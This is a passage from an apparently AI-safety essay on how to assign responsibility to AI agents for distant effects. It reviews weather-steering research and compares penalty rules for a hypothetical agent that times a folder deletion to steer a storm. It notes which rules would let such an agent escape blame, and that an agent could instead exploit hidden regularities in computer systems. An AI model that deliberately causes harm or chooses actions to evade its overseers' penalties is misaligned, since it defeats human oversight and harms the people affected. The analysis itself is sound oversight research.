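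Whether an agent could steer a storm in the same way depends on how predictable the weather is. Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting specific weather events at about two weeks. Recent work with machine learning has challenged that limit, though not yet in a way that would help an agent plan ahead.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model trained on past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the initial state of the atmosphere to make GraphCast's forecast match what later happened. This reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts adjusted over 32 days, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard and still showed some skill at 33 days.

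The method works only if the outcome is already known, so it shows that good starting conditions exist, not that a forecaster could find them in time. Some of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%. In a later study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. They could not tell from the better forecasts alone whether they had corrected the weather data or the model.

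Machine-learning weather models also misrepresent how small disturbances grow. In physics-based simulations, the smallest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found no such rapid growth in machine-learning models with the usual training data. They attribute this to the data, which omit small, fast motions of the air. The models learn how those motions affect large weather systems on average, but not how quickly they amplify errors. Missing this rapid growth seems to improve the forecasts. The version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere but was useful for only 2 days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four models that forecast probabilities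 also reproduce the rapid early growth poorly.

An agent with such a model could therefore forecast storms well and still badly underestimate its own effect on them. In GraphCast, small differences double about once a day. At that rate, a difference of one part in a trillion takes about 40 days to become large, so simulations with and without the deletion would stay almost identical for weeks. A designer who used them to measure how much the two worlds actually differ would wrongly conclude that they hardly differ at all.

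AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that no amount of intelligence can overcome chaos. In one story it considers, an AI's remark slightly changes a person's tone of voice, which starts a long chain of events that ends in the AI taking over. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because it would pass through something unpredictable, much as nobody can plan a pinball's path beyond a few bounces. This is a strong argument that an AI couldn't steer a storm with one well-timed deletion, but AI Impacts notes that someone who adjusts their interventions every day might still control the weather to some extent.

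Simulations give this some support. Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* reports that Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun kept a simple two-regime chaotic system in one regime at least 80% of the time, by checking it regularly and nudging it whenever their forecasts predicted a switch. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) weakened a simulated cyclone by removing water vapour near the sea surface. Their program chose new locations every hour for three days, using imperfect one-hour forecasts. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, but it would have to cut evaporation there by roughly 25–50%, and the method failed when restricted to the smallest areas.

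Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model*, simulated small, targeted changes to the atmosphere six days before Hurricane Sandy reached land in 2012. The targeted changes moved the storm's track by 323 kilometres, while changes of equal energy in random places moved it by an average of 98 kilometres. Even the targeted changes would need more energy than current engineering can deliver. The comparison comes from a machine-learning model, so it may understate how far random changes would move a real storm.

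On this evidence, steering the weather would take repeated interventions on a scale that overseers would almost certainly notice. An agent is more likely to exploit hidden regularities in computer systems, where it may know the code and one command can be enough to produce the effect it wants.

### The same storm under each rule

The storm is still a useful test of the rules, because it separates what an agent causes from what it can foresee. Suppose the storm strikes place 63 thirty days after the deletion and does damage of size 1. One agent cannot predict the storm at all, while the other, imaginary for now, predicts it perfectly and times the deletion to send it there.

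| Rule | Cannot predict the storm | Steers the storm |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0.99 | 1 |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | At least 0.99 | 1 |
| Production | 1 | 1 |
| Risk standard | 0 | 1 if steering is itself wrongful |
| Discount of 0.99 a day | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Discount of 0.8 a step, ten steps | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Reliability or forecast difference, overseers' forecast | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability or forecast difference, agent's forecast | 0 | 1 |
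| Sensitivity | About 0.01 | About 0.01 |

*Expected penalty for the damage at place 63. The daily and per-step discounts apply to the but-for penalty.*

The but-for figure is 0.99 because there was a 1% chance that the storm would have struck place 63 anyway. Even if it would have, the Halpern–Pearl penalty may apply, provided that holding some of the intermediate weather fixed reveals that the strike depended on the warm disk. The production figure is 1 because an unbroken physical process connects the disk to the storm, though this test also counts everyone who boiled a kettle that night as having helped to produce it.

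Discounting over thirty days removes only about a quarter of the penalty. Discounting by the number of steps would remove almost all of it if there were a hundred steps instead of ten. The sensitivity figure is the share of nights with slightly different conditions on which the same deletion would still have sent the storm to place 63. Discounting by this figure therefore excuses even an agent that steers the storm on purpose.

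If the designer leaves the weather out of the model, every rule that relies on the model gives 0 for both agents.

Using the agent's own forecast gives the result most people would want in both columns. But it would also impose the full penalty on an agent that foresaw the storm and deleted the folder at its usual time for unrelated reasons. The risk standard can distinguish that agent from one that steers, if the company's rules prohibit choosing a moment in order to do harm. Enforcing such a rule would require evidence of why the agent chose that moment, such as a log showing that it compared the storm's path for several deletion times before sending the command.
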